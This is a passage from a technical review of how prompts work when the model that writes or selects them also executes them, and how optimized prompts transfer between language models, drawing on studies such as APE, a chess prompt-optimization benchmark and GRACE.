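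*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. The prompt tells the model to choose the disk for each move by writing the move number in binary and finding the rightmost 1. For move 12, which is 1100 in binary, the rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third disk moves. The disks have shuffled labels to prevent the model from reciting a memorized solution. Accuracy still falls as the number of moves grows, and the decline fits a model in which small random errors accumulate.

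*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest experiment, which involves no puzzles. Models were given a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of common words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt supplies the method and all the necessary facts, so the model has nothing to plan or discover.

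Among models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per step would produce this result, but the error rate rose as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The models made more new mistakes when the record contained more of them. Larger models were no less prone to this, but Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were not affected.

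Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions stronger models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, Gemini's accuracy per step would be about 99.8% and GPT-5's about 99.99%. A test with 100 one-step questions would almost never distinguish the two. With 400 steps per question, the same correct description would score above 80% on GPT-5 and Claude but below 80% on Grok and Gemini. The description's score therefore depends heavily on the length of the test items.

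The score also depends on how the executor runs the description. *LEAD* (2026) reports on long puzzles in which the prompt already contains the solution strategy. Models were more reliable when they handled each step in isolation, and the gain came mainly from separating the steps rather than from having less text to process. The same description and model could therefore get different scores depending on how an evaluator divides the work.

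### Correct rules that models don't apply

Making a description more explicit can also improve the second factor. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. A second prompt added a procedure: assume the answer is yes, scan from left to right, and change it to no at the first counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and moderate sequences, although accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. The original question already stated the task in full, so the added procedure presumably helped the model carry out the task.

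Failures also occur in problems with only a few steps. In one case from *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a fictional fox has seven "ashen frosts". Being in a certain garden makes it starve, starving makes it lose three other objects, and it loses two frosts for each of those objects. The right answer is one. The model had all the rules but answered seven, because it applied the first rule and skipped the rest. We can't tell from a single case how common this is, but length is very unlikely to have caused this failure.

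The executor's prior can also make a correct description fail. *Absurd World* (2026) describes small tasks whose rules are complete but contradict what a model would normally expect, and models fail on them because of the contradiction. Similarly, the small Qwen models kept choosing the correct answer when told to choose an incorrect one. In the sorting example, both executors are assumed to always read the precise description as intended, which becomes risky when the intended task is unusual.

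Liu and colleagues measure reading and execution separately by asking the agent about the rule before it acts. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the questions about robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of those tasks. If the answers are a fair measure of reading, the second factor, execution, is only about 0.2. The descriptions and the interface probably didn't cause the failures, because a person had completed every version of every task through the same interface.

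Weaker models show a similar gap on longer computer tasks. Liu and colleagues graded the tasks by how hard they are to execute, independently of the rule. With written rules, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 80.6% of the easy tasks, 18.9% of the medium ones and 8.1% of the hard ones. In the medium and hard tasks, the rule covers only one part of a longer workflow, so a low score may come from steps the rule doesn't mention.

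Asking the agent a question about the rule is an imperfect test of whether it understood the description. The question draws the agent's attention to the rule just before the task begins, and a model that answers correctly may still lose track of the rule halfway through. But the answer can show whether the agent understood a low-scoring description at all, which execution accuracy alone cannot show.

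## When the same model writes and executes the description

A description may also score higher on the model that produced it than on an equally capable model. Honovich and colleagues acknowledged this possibility for InstructGPT. The own-model advantage is the extra score a description gets when the model that wrote or selected it also executes it. An engineer loses this advantage when the model changes. It misleads an auditor from the start, because it raises the score without making the description more accurate.

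### Automatic Prompt Engineer

Zhou and colleagues built Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a system that also uses the executor's scores to choose a description. The writer first proposes candidates, usually from the same prompt as in the first instruction induction experiments, with five input-output pairs. APE then scores each candidate on the executor. To save computation, it tests every candidate on a few training examples and uses more examples only for those that pass a threshold. It keeps the highest scorers, and a language model can then write variations of them with the same meaning for APE to score. Zhou and colleagues found that these extra rounds improved the candidates overall but seldom the best one, so by default APE draws 50 candidates and doesn't write variations.

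In the main experiment, InstructGPT was the writer, the selector and the executor. The winning instructions reached an interquartile mean of 0.810 across the 24 instruction induction tasks, against 0.749 for human-written ones. (An interquartile mean averages the middle half of the values, so a few very easy or very hard tasks don't affect it much.)

The human instructions were the gold ones that Honovich and colleagues had checked for correctness, and they had not been selected by their scores on InstructGPT. Each machine-written instruction had been selected because it scored higher on InstructGPT than dozens of other candidates. The comparison is therefore partly between selected and unselected instructions. Selecting the best of 50 human-written instructions per task in the same way would show how much of the difference comes from selection.

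APE's reported match with people on all 24 tasks also depends partly on tuning. With its earlier settings, APE reached the human level on 19 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then found better settings and reran the other five, which raised the passivization score from 0.62 to 1.00.

### Exchanging instructions between InstructGPT and GPT-3

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the instructions also work on a model that took no part in writing or selecting them. They used six tasks: antonyms, choosing the cause, passivization, second letter, sentiment, and translation from English to French. InstructGPT wrote and selected one set of instructions, and GPT-3, the model OpenAI fine-tuned to make InstructGPT, wrote and selected another. The researchers then tested each set on the other model and compared both sets with human-written instructions.

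Accuracy dropped both when GPT-3 followed InstructGPT's instructions and when InstructGPT followed GPT-3's. Zhou and colleagues call the drop significant but show its size only in a bar chart. GPT-3 did poorly with human instructions and much better with its own. InstructGPT did about as well with human instructions as with its own on four of the six tasks, and better with human instructions on the other two.

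Worked examples may explain GPT-3's results, since five of its six winning instructions contain them. The winner for passivization is little more than a sentence about authors and a banker followed by its passive form, and it scored 1.00. The winner for sentiment includes short reviews with their labels and scored 0.91. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so examples would suit it better than instructions, whoever wrote them. Comparing its output with a set of examples written by a person would have been fairer than comparing it with a human instruction. The examples weren't always right. GPT-3's instruction for the second-letter task, which scored 0.42, gives "a" as the output for "defiance" and surrounds it with text about rhymes.

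Zhou and colleagues conclude that the match between the selector and the executor is crucial. The exchange can't establish this by itself, because the writer changed along with the selector. But they also had three other models write instructions for the six tasks while InstructGPT still selected and executed them. OPT-175B and Codex nearly matched InstructGPT as writers. GLM-130B did worst, and its instructions were very short. For choosing the cause, its selected instruction was "read each sentence aloud", which scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. For passivization it was "read the input sentence", which still scored 0.64, presumably because of the executor prior that had raised the score of GPT-3's phrase about the friend.

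Changing the writer therefore lowered the score only slightly, as long as the new writer produced usable candidates and InstructGPT chose among them. This supports the conclusion about selection, though with reservations, because Codex is closely related to InstructGPT and several of OPT's winning descriptions contain worked examples.

### Phrasing, omission and selection

An own-model advantage can arise from phrasing. When two descriptions state the same facts, a model may do better with the one whose words and layout resemble its own. The robot policy that lost almost half of its success when researchers paraphrased its commands shows how much wording can matter, although the original wording came from the policy's training data, not the policy itself.

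The model writing the description may also omit what it would assume anyway. If it sorts alphabetically by default, it can write only "Sort the list" and still execute the description correctly, but another model may sort differently. The 63-token prompt that worked only on Qwen-2.5-32b had similar gaps, though they came from deleting text rather than from a writer's assumptions. Omissions also deprive human readers of information, which peculiar phrasing doesn't necessarily do.

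An experimenter can edit the description to find out whether phrasing or omission explains the writer's lead over other executors. If adding the missing facts raises the other executors' scores to the writer's level, the cause was omission. If the facts were already complete and the lead disappears when a third model rewords them, the cause was phrasing.

Selection can produce an own-model advantage even when some other model wrote all the candidates. Suppose a candidate's measured score is the sum of its general quality, its fit with this particular executor, and its luck with the inputs in the test. Choosing the highest score favours candidates that are high on all three. If the three parts vary independently among the candidates, with normal distributions and standard deviations $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_l$, the best of *k* candidates is expected to beat the average candidate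 by

$$c_k\,\sigma = c_k\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma} + c_k\,\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma} + c_k\,\frac{\sigma_l^2}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_q^2+\sigma_f^2+\sigma_l^2$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.25 for 50 candidates. The three terms are the contributions of quality, fit and luck.

If the standard deviations were 10 points for quality, 5 for fit and 5 for luck (invented figures), the winner would lead the average candidate by about 28 points on the examples used for selection. On new inputs with the same executor, the lead would fall to 23 points because luck no longer contributes. With a different executor, it would fall to 18 because fit no longer contributes either. Testing on held-out inputs, as APE does, corrects for luck but leaves the fit in the score.

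The rhyming task is an extreme case of selecting descriptions for something other than their content. One of APE's five finalists asked for a word that rhymes with each input and scored 0.55. The other four, which were about writing a function that capitalizes a word or its first letter, scored 0.99 or 1.00. InstructGPT responded to these four by repeating the input, which the scoring script counted as correct because every word rhymes with itself. A model that took the instruction literally and wrote code would score zero.

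When Zhou and colleagues added worked examples with ordinary rhymes, even InstructGPT's accuracy with the winning instruction fell from 1.00 to 0.03, while its accuracy with the instruction that correctly described the task rose to 0.61. Selecting instructions by their scores with the examples in place reduced the problem.

In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent searched for a prompt that would help a model with AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The candidate with the best validation score solved 49.3% of 150 test problems. The agent instead submitted a new prompt that had not been validated, which solved 52.0%. The difference of four problems may be luck, and is far too small to show that the agent's judgement beat the validation scores. Still, after sixteen rounds of candidates, the best one had no visible lead over a prompt that had skipped validation.

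### Changing one role at a time

To separate selection from authorship, an experiment has to vary the writer, the selector and the executor independently. With two models, A and B, there are eight combinations. In each of them, one model writes a pool of candidates, one picks a winner by its own scores, and one executes the winner on new inputs. Let $s(w,v,e)$ be the resulting accuracy, with *w* for the writer, *v* for the selector and *e* for the executor. The advantage of executing one's own writing is

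$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[s(A,A,A)-s(B,A,A)\big]+\big[s(B,B,B)-s(A,B,B)\big]\Big\}$$

Each bracket changes the writer and keeps everything else the same. If A is simply the better writer, its skill raises the first bracket and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out (provided the skill is worth equally many points on both executors). The advantage of being one's own selector is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[s(A,A,A)-s(A,B,A)\big]+\big[s(B,B,B)-s(B,A,B)\big]\Big\}$$

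Phrasing and omission both fall under the writer's advantage, so telling them apart still requires the edited versions.

For InstructGPT and GPT-3, the APE experiments cover five of the eight combinations.

| Writer | Selector | Executor | Tested in the APE experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | InstructGPT | InstructGPT | Yes, main experiment |
| InstructGPT | InstructGPT | GPT-3 | Yes, exchange of instructions |
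| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Yes, exchange of instructions |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Yes, exchange of instructions |
| GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT | Yes, comparison of eight writers |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | No |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | No |
| GPT-3 | InstructGPT | GPT-3 | No |

Neither the writer's advantage nor the selector's can be calculated, because the first requires one of the missing combinations and the second requires the other two. In the comparison of eight writers, even small models produced some good instructions if they wrote enough candidates, which again suggests that a good selector can make up for a weak writer.

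Later experiments that separate the roles usually have one model write the prompt and another execute it. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini both to execute prompts and to choose between them by comparing their outputs, without an answer key. The average score on five benchmarks was 66.9 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer and 66.3 with GPT-4o, so sharing a developer with the executor gave the writer no visible advantage. A standard request to reason step by step scored 63.8. The main experiments didn't include GPT-4o-mini as a writer, which would be needed to measure the effect of a model executing its own prompts.

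Another option is to leave out the selector. In *RLPE* (2026), several models each wrote ten prompts after seeing records of a task model's attempts. Each writer's score was the average over all ten, so no writer was scored on a single lucky prompt. The writers still differed on Enigmata, a puzzle benchmark, where a model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts improved a set of starting prompts by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the gains were almost equal, at 4.7 and 4.4. This training could teach a writer either how to write good prompts in general or what works on one particular model. Running the same prompts on a second executor would help distinguish the two.

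### Prompts made from a model's own mistakes

A model can benefit from a prompt made for it even when another model wrote the prompt. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) gave programming problems to four small models, two Qwen3 and two Gemma-4. Each model answered both directly and after writing out its reasoning. The researchers collected the cases in which reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse.

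GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed each case from the two answers and the written reasoning. GPT-5.4 then condensed the diagnoses into three candidate prompts with general advice, such as checking the types of the values before predicting whether a program will crash. The researchers chose one candidate based on the small model's scores on a validation set. They ran the chosen prompt on that model and on the other three, with reasoning switched off, and measured the change from the original task prompt.

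| Task | Gain with own prompt (points) | Gain with another model's prompt (points) | Cross-model comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting exceptions | 6.0 | 4.4 | 60 |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 3.6 | 2.7 | 48 |
| Predicting a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 | 60 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 | 60 |
| All | 3.5 | 1.3 | 228 |

Models did better with their own prompts on all four tasks, by 2.2 points overall. The small models' phrasing and omissions can't explain this, because GPT-5.4 wrote every prompt. The gap could still come from diagnosing the model's own mistakes, from selecting prompts on its own scores, or from chance. Chance is a plausible contributor because the 228 comparisons come from only twelve ordered pairs of models and reuse the same prompts and problems, and each answer is a single random sample.

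Selection could have only a limited effect, because there were only three candidates and, for predicting exceptions, about 80 validation problems. It could still account for a point or two if the candidates differed a lot in how well they suited the model. The average score of all three candidates on each model would show how much selection contributed.

Faisal and colleagues found that borrowed prompts fixed 47.3% of the failures that only the receiving model had made, and only 21.3% of the failures that both models shared. If the diagnosis of mistakes were the main reason, we might expect the reverse. But problems that both models fail are probably harder on average, so the diagnosis may still matter. Borrowing between similar models did not always help. Prompts made for the larger Gemma model raised the smaller one's accuracy by 4.2 points on average, while prompts made for the smaller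 one lowered the larger one's by 2.4 points.

The same study also varied the writer. When one of the small models replaced both GPT models, average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points on predicting exceptions and by 3.8 to 11.4 points on predicting inputs. The losses on predicting inputs are larger than the 3.5-point gain, so these prompts were on average worse than the original task prompt. In each of these runs, one of the four executors was following advice it had written itself. Faisal and colleagues report only the average over all four, which hides any advantage that executor had, but any such advantage didn't make up for the loss of a more capable writer.

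### Preferring a text and executing it

Models have favoured their own text when acting as judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, one of them its own. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

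A model may prefer its own summaries because they really are better, but two models can't both be right to prefer their own over the other's. For each pair of models, the two preferences for their own summaries added up to more than one, whereas those of unbiased judges would add up to exactly one. Adding the preferences cancels any real difference in quality, as in the crossed design, but here the models are judging rather than executing.

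Self-recognition seems to contribute to this bias. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose with self-recognition. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels naming each summary's source, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled as their own, though only on one of the two datasets. All three models are now several generations old.

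A more recent experiment found no such bias in how models treat corrections to their own writing. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts by four mid-tier models. Each draft broke an instruction that a program can check, such as writing only in capitals. The program also confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the error. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation where it had written the draft. A model from another family made the same decision without being told who wrote it.

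Authors rejected 15.3% of these valid edits and outsiders rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no sign that authors were more reluctant to accept edits. However, outsiders rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits, depending on whose drafts they were reviewing, while the authors' rates all stayed close to 15%. Strict outsiders could therefore have hidden some reluctance among the authors. Guey and Bougault don't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

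Neither experiment tests whether models execute their own descriptions better. A model could prefer its own description to another model's and still get the same number of inputs right with both. It could also do better with its own description without preferring it, because its habits supply what the text leaves out. Accepting a correction is a separate ability, since the model only has to recognize that the edit is an improvement.

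Self-preference in judging could affect execution accuracy indirectly, by influencing which description is selected. A model that reads the candidates and picks the one it rates highest may favour its own writing. Selecting by the number of correct answers avoids this bias. In the method of Xiang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini is the judge, but it generated both of the outputs it compares, so self-preference favours neither prompt.

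The most direct evidence about authorship comes from descriptions of models' choices rather than of tasks. *The Quine Test* (2026) reports that, when the recorded choices and the writing prompt were held fixed, models' descriptions of their own choices were only 0.011 more faithful than another model's descriptions of the same choices (95% confidence interval −0.018 to +0.040).

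## Moving optimized prompts between models

A transfer table like the one Alfageeh and colleagues made for their shortened prompts can also show whether a prompt optimized for one model helps other models.

### The chess benchmark

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for optimizing prompts and half for testing them. Each puzzle requires one to five moves. The model receives each position as a line of text, with the side to move and a list of the legal moves, and returns one move. It solves the puzzle only if every move matches the reference solution. All models start from the same instruction: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best ..."

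Lesort and colleagues ran six optimizers on eight models. An optimizer is a program that searches for a better prompt by trying candidates on the training puzzles. Two of them, BFS and BRS, keep the original sentence and add solved puzzles as examples. COPRO rewrites only the instructions. MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA can change both the instructions and the examples, though in practice GEPA mostly wrote longer instructions. A ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote all the new instructions, so none of the eight had the advantage of following its own.

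The best prompt found for each model was then run three times on each of the other models. GPT-5.6 Luna served only as an executor, because its best prompt was still the original sentence. That left seven source models and 49 pairs of source and executor. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and didn't change in two.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from optimization, improving by an average of 7.6 points with SIMBA, but the prompt optimized on it lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. The prompt that transferred best came from Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Jev had solved 7.3% of the puzzles with the original sentence. Its optimized prompt raised the accuracy of all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most from it, rising from 14.49% to 17.59%, which is higher than the 16.28%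 it averaged with the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself.

Lesort and colleagues conclude that how much a prompt helps its own model is distinct from how much it helps other models. But these two prompts are also different kinds of prompt.

### Examples and instructions

The reported averages and spreads are enough to infer roughly which optimizer produced each prompt. Jev's prompt must come from GEPA, because no run of another optimizer could have scored as high. Flash Lite's must come from SIMBA, MIPROv2 or BRS, all of which put solved puzzles in its prompts. The SIMBA prompts for Flash Lite were about 78% examples by length. One of them is the original sentence followed by three solved puzzles, so its task description is unchanged.

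The scores below are averages over three optimization runs, with each model executing the prompts optimized for it.

| Model | Original prompt (%) | BFS, examples only (%) | GEPA, mostly instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 14.6 | 16.3 |
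| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 32.4 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 23.2 | 31.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 32.2 |

Flash Lite is the only model that did better with BFS than with GEPA. Four of the other seven did worse with the examples BFS picked for them than with the original sentence, and Luna lost 8.5 points. Flash Lite's prompt may therefore have failed on other models because it relied on examples, rather than because it came from a different model. Luna and Muse Spark write out long reasoning before they answer, and examples that show only the move may discourage this. Whatever the reason, the failure is weak evidence of how well a description transfers, because most or all of the prompt's gain came from its examples.

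Jev's result is also less surprising given that GEPA raised the average score of six of the eight models when it optimized prompts for them directly. Its instructions seem to suit most of these models. A fairer test of portability would compare prompts of the same kind, for example by running the GEPA prompts for Jev and Flash Lite on the same executors.

### How many puzzles a gain represents

All seven models improved, but at least one solved only one more puzzle on average, a gain of 0.18 points on the 559-puzzle test. DeepSeek's gain of 3.10 points, or about 17 puzzles, is harder to attribute to chance, but as the largest of the seven gains it is also the most likely to have benefited from luck.

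Lesort and colleagues tested each gain for statistical significance by comparing three runs of the new prompt with three runs of the original. They set the models to respond with as little randomness as possible, so the runs differed little. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same outputs every time, so they counted any nonzero change in its score as significant. This kind of test can show that a gain would recur on the same 559 puzzles, but not that it would appear on new ones. They also didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. With 49 pairs and a 5% threshold, two or three would pass on average even if no prompt had any effect.

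The choice of source prompts adds a bias. For each model, Lesort and colleagues picked the prompt with the highest accuracy on the test puzzles, from up to 18 optimization runs, and then measured transfer on the same puzzles. Luck therefore inflates the native scores more than the transfer scores, which makes the prompts look more specific to their source model than they are. Lesort and colleagues provide scripts for making new puzzle sets, so a third set would be easy to make and would remove this bias.

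Several models also score too low for their results to show much about a prompt. GPT-4o Mini solved about 33 test puzzles with the original sentence, and four of the eight models solved fewer than 12%. Of the test puzzles, 240 need three to five correct moves, and optimization rarely helped any model complete these.

Excluding Jev's prompt reduces the number of improvements from 31 to 24. Accuracy fell in 16 of the remaining 42 pairs. This split could easily arise if gains and losses were equally likely. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a prompt's effect varies with the executor, but weaker evidence that optimized prompts usually help other models.

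### Two ways to read a transfer score

Whether a transferred prompt seems to work well depends on what its score is compared with. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) optimized prompts for several models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. GPT-5 scored 99.39% with its own best prompt, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.70% with the same prompt. Llama reached only 79.47% with its own best prompt, so most of the gap between the two models comes from Llama's weaker programming. Measuring the prompt's effect requires comparing different prompts on the same model.

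There are two natural comparisons. Write $s(p, T)$ for the score of prompt *p* on the target model *T*, with $p_0$ for the original prompt, $p_S$ for the one optimized on the source model and $p_T$ for the one optimized on the target. Then

$$\text{gain} = s(p_S, T) - s(p_0, T), \qquad \text{shortfall} = s(p_T, T) - s(p_S, T)$$

The gain measures whether the borrowed prompt is better than an unoptimized one, while the shortfall measures how much better the target model would do with a prompt optimized for it. Lesort and colleagues report the gain, whereas Wang and colleagues use the shortfall to define what they call model drifting.

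Llama's shortfall with GPT-5's prompt is 10.8 points. But Llama scored 68.70% with both that prompt and the default one, so the borrowed prompt neither helped nor hurt. Wang and colleagues' opening example has the same ambiguity. The model o3 scored 92.27% with GPT-4o's prompt and 98.37% with its own, and they present the difference as a loss from switching models. They later note that GPT-4o's prompt can also be viewed as a default prompt. On that reading, the six points measure the benefit of optimization rather than a loss from the switch.

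A shortfall is also guaranteed if $p_T$ is the best possible prompt for the target, so only its size is informative. In practice, an optimizer finds a good prompt rather than the best one, so the shortfall can be negative. This happened when DeepSeek used Jev's chess prompt, which beat the average result of every optimizer run on DeepSeek.

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives enough results to calculate both quantities. Its optimizer, GRACE, revises a prompt using three questions the model got right and three it got wrong. It keeps the revision only if the score on a separate validation set improves. After five rejected revisions in a row, it has a model shorten the prompt and replace narrow rules with more general ones.

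Shi and colleagues optimized prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks, raising its average score from 77.5% to 94.1%. The same prompts raised Llama-3.3-70B from 77.9% to 85.2% and GPT-4.1 from 74.3% to 80.2%, gains that were 43% and 35% as large as DeepSeek-V3's. In a separate experiment, they ran their optimization method, GRACE, directly on GPT-4.1.

| Task, with GPT-4.1 as executor | Original prompt (%) | Prompt optimized for DeepSeek-V3 (%) | Prompt optimized for GPT-4.1 (%) |
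|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 43.0 | 52.0 | 94.5 |
| Translation errors | 72.9 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Sarcasm | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Movie recommendation | 75.0 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 87.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| Average | 74.3 | 80.2 | 93.8 |

The borrowed prompts gained 5.9 points on average but still scored 13.6 points below the native ones. As in the chess benchmark, the native scores are probably a little too high, because Shi and colleagues report the best test result among the prompts that did well in validation. That bias is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 points on geometric shapes.

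### Why some prompts transfer better

How well a prompt transfers seems to depend on the type of task. For movie recommendation, DeepSeek's prompt gave GPT-4.1 about three quarters of the gain it got from its own prompt. For geometric shapes, where the model must name the figure that a series of drawing commands produces, DeepSeek's prompt gave it less than a fifth of that gain. GPT-4.1 scored 94.5% on the shapes task with its own prompt, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the poor transfer.

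One possible explanation, guessed from the scores, is that the two tasks need different kinds of help. Recommending a film depends on what the answer key counts as similar, and a prompt can state that criterion to any capable model. Working out a shape from coordinates takes a multi-step procedure, and two models may go wrong at different steps. Adding the missing parts of GPT-4.1's prompt to DeepSeek's, one at a time, would show which parts GPT-4.1 needed.

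Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found even worse transfer in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of how far an open model can stand in for a closed one. They used GEPA to optimize a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, for each of eleven models. The task came from ANLI, a benchmark in which the model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Every model then ran every other model's prompt on 400 test questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points across the 110 pairs.

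In these tests, 90.4% of the answers were the same as with the original prompt, and about 38 of the 400 answers changed in a typical pair. With so few changes, chance alone could move a single score by about 1.5 points, so the average is more reliable than any one cell of the table. The optimized prompts had little effect on other models, and that effect was slightly harmful on balance.

Prompts may help less on ANLI because the three possible answers are easy to state, and errors on hard questions probably don't come from misunderstanding what is being asked. The optimization was also short, with 20 steps of 20 questions each, so the prompts may have adapted to a few particular errors. GRACE ran for up to 80 steps and checked every revision on a validation set.

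Chlenski and colleagues also tested whether a prompt affects different models in the same way. They gave all eleven models the same ten alternative prompts and recorded how each prompt changed each model's leaning between possible answers on every question. On average, the changes in one model accounted for only 9% of the variation in the changes in another. If a prompt worked mainly through the information it contains about the task, we might expect it to change different models' answers to many of the same questions. The models started with different errors, which would weaken the relationship, but the low figure suggests that a prompt can help two models equally for different reasons.

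Transfer may also depend on whether the source model is weaker or stronger than the target. A weak model may need explicit instructions, which a stronger model can also follow, but a strong model's prompt can omit things that a weaker one needs. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts from small models helped larger ones but not the reverse, and the transfer from Jev to DeepSeek fits this pattern.

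The HumanEval results seem to fit as well. GPT-5 scored 96.95% with the prompt optimized for Llama, four problems short of its own best, while Llama scored well below its best with GPT-5's prompt. But GPT-5 solves nearly all the problems anyway, so even an unsuitable prompt can't lower its score much. The two Gemma models that Faisal and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern. The larger model's prompts helped the smaller one, while the smaller model's prompts harmed the larger. The direction of transfer alone is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a prompt will work.

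The way an optimizer writes prompts may matter more. Shi and colleagues also transferred prompts from PromptAgent, an older optimizer that revises prompts by analysing errors. PromptAgent raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 12 points, but the same prompts raised the other two models' scores by only 2.1 and 2.4, about a fifth as much. GRACE's prompts kept roughly twice that share of their gain. GRACE's compression step could explain this, because it removes rules that apply only to a few training questions. Alfageeh and colleagues found that shortened prompts tended to transfer less well, but their procedure deleted whatever one model could do without, whereas GRACE's compression is meant to replace specific details with general guidance.

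### Answers in the wrong form

A prompt usually specifies both the task and the format of the answer. A prompt moved to another model can convey the task perfectly and still score zero because the scoring script can't parse the output. In the chess benchmark, the models that write text had to return each move in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and an answer that couldn't be parsed counted as wrong.

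If the script can read a share *f* of the answers, and a share *a* of the readable ones are correct, the score is

$$s = f \times a$$

As an invented example, suppose a model finds the right answer 30% of the time but formats only 80% of its answers correctly, so it scores 24%. An optimizer that adds "return only the JSON object" could raise the score to 30% without adding any information about the task. A second model that already formats its answers correctly would gain nothing from that prompt. A third might respond to the same words by skipping its working, and score lower. The transfer table would show a gain, a failure to transfer and a loss, but not that all three results came from a formatting instruction.

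The chess results give some reason to suspect this. With the original prompt, 9.0% of Muse Spark's moves and 4.9% of Flash Lite's counted as illegal, although the prompt listed every legal move. Lesort and colleagues think bad formatting may have caused some of these errors, and that better formatting instructions could raise some models' scores.

Jev had no such errors to correct because it chooses directly from the legal moves. An optimizer could improve its score only by helping it choose better moves, which may be part of why the prompt optimized for it helped every other model. Optimizing a prompt for a text-writing model whose answers are also restricted to legal moves would test this explanation.

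Models from different developers can also use different message formats. Wang and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which has an "ipython" message type for calls to outside tools. GPT models have no such type, so instructions that rely on it would not apply to them.

Format may also explain an odd failure in their experiments. They used GEPA to optimize a prompt for Llama-3.1-70B on one collection of programming tasks and then tested the prompt on other collections.

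| Benchmark, with Llama-3.1-70B as executor | GPT-4o's prompt, unchanged (%) | GEPA prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.7 | 36.0 |
| MBPP | 65.6 | 25.9 |
| APPS | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| xCodeEval | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| CodeContests | 20.2 | 19.0 |

The GEPA prompt roughly halved the scores on the two easy benchmarks and left the three hard ones almost unchanged. Worse programming seems unlikely to produce this pattern. HumanEval requires a function with a specific name, whereas competition problems usually require a complete program that reads its own input. The training tasks included competition problems, so the prompt may have led Llama to write the wrong kind of program for the easy benchmarks. Wang and colleagues offer the broader explanation that GEPA's prompts can overfit to the training tasks. Reading a few dozen failed outputs would show whether the form of the answer was the problem.

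Publishing *f* and *a* separately would make transfer tables much easier to interpret. If a description lowers only *f*, an evaluator can change the script or add a standard formatting instruction and rerun the test. A fall in *a* is more likely to come from the description or the executor's ability to follow it.

### Fitting the prompt to its target

Someone who only needs a working prompt can simply optimize again for the new model. Shi and colleagues conclude that a prompt works best on the model it was optimized for, and Wang and colleagues argue that companies should adapt their prompts whenever they switch models.

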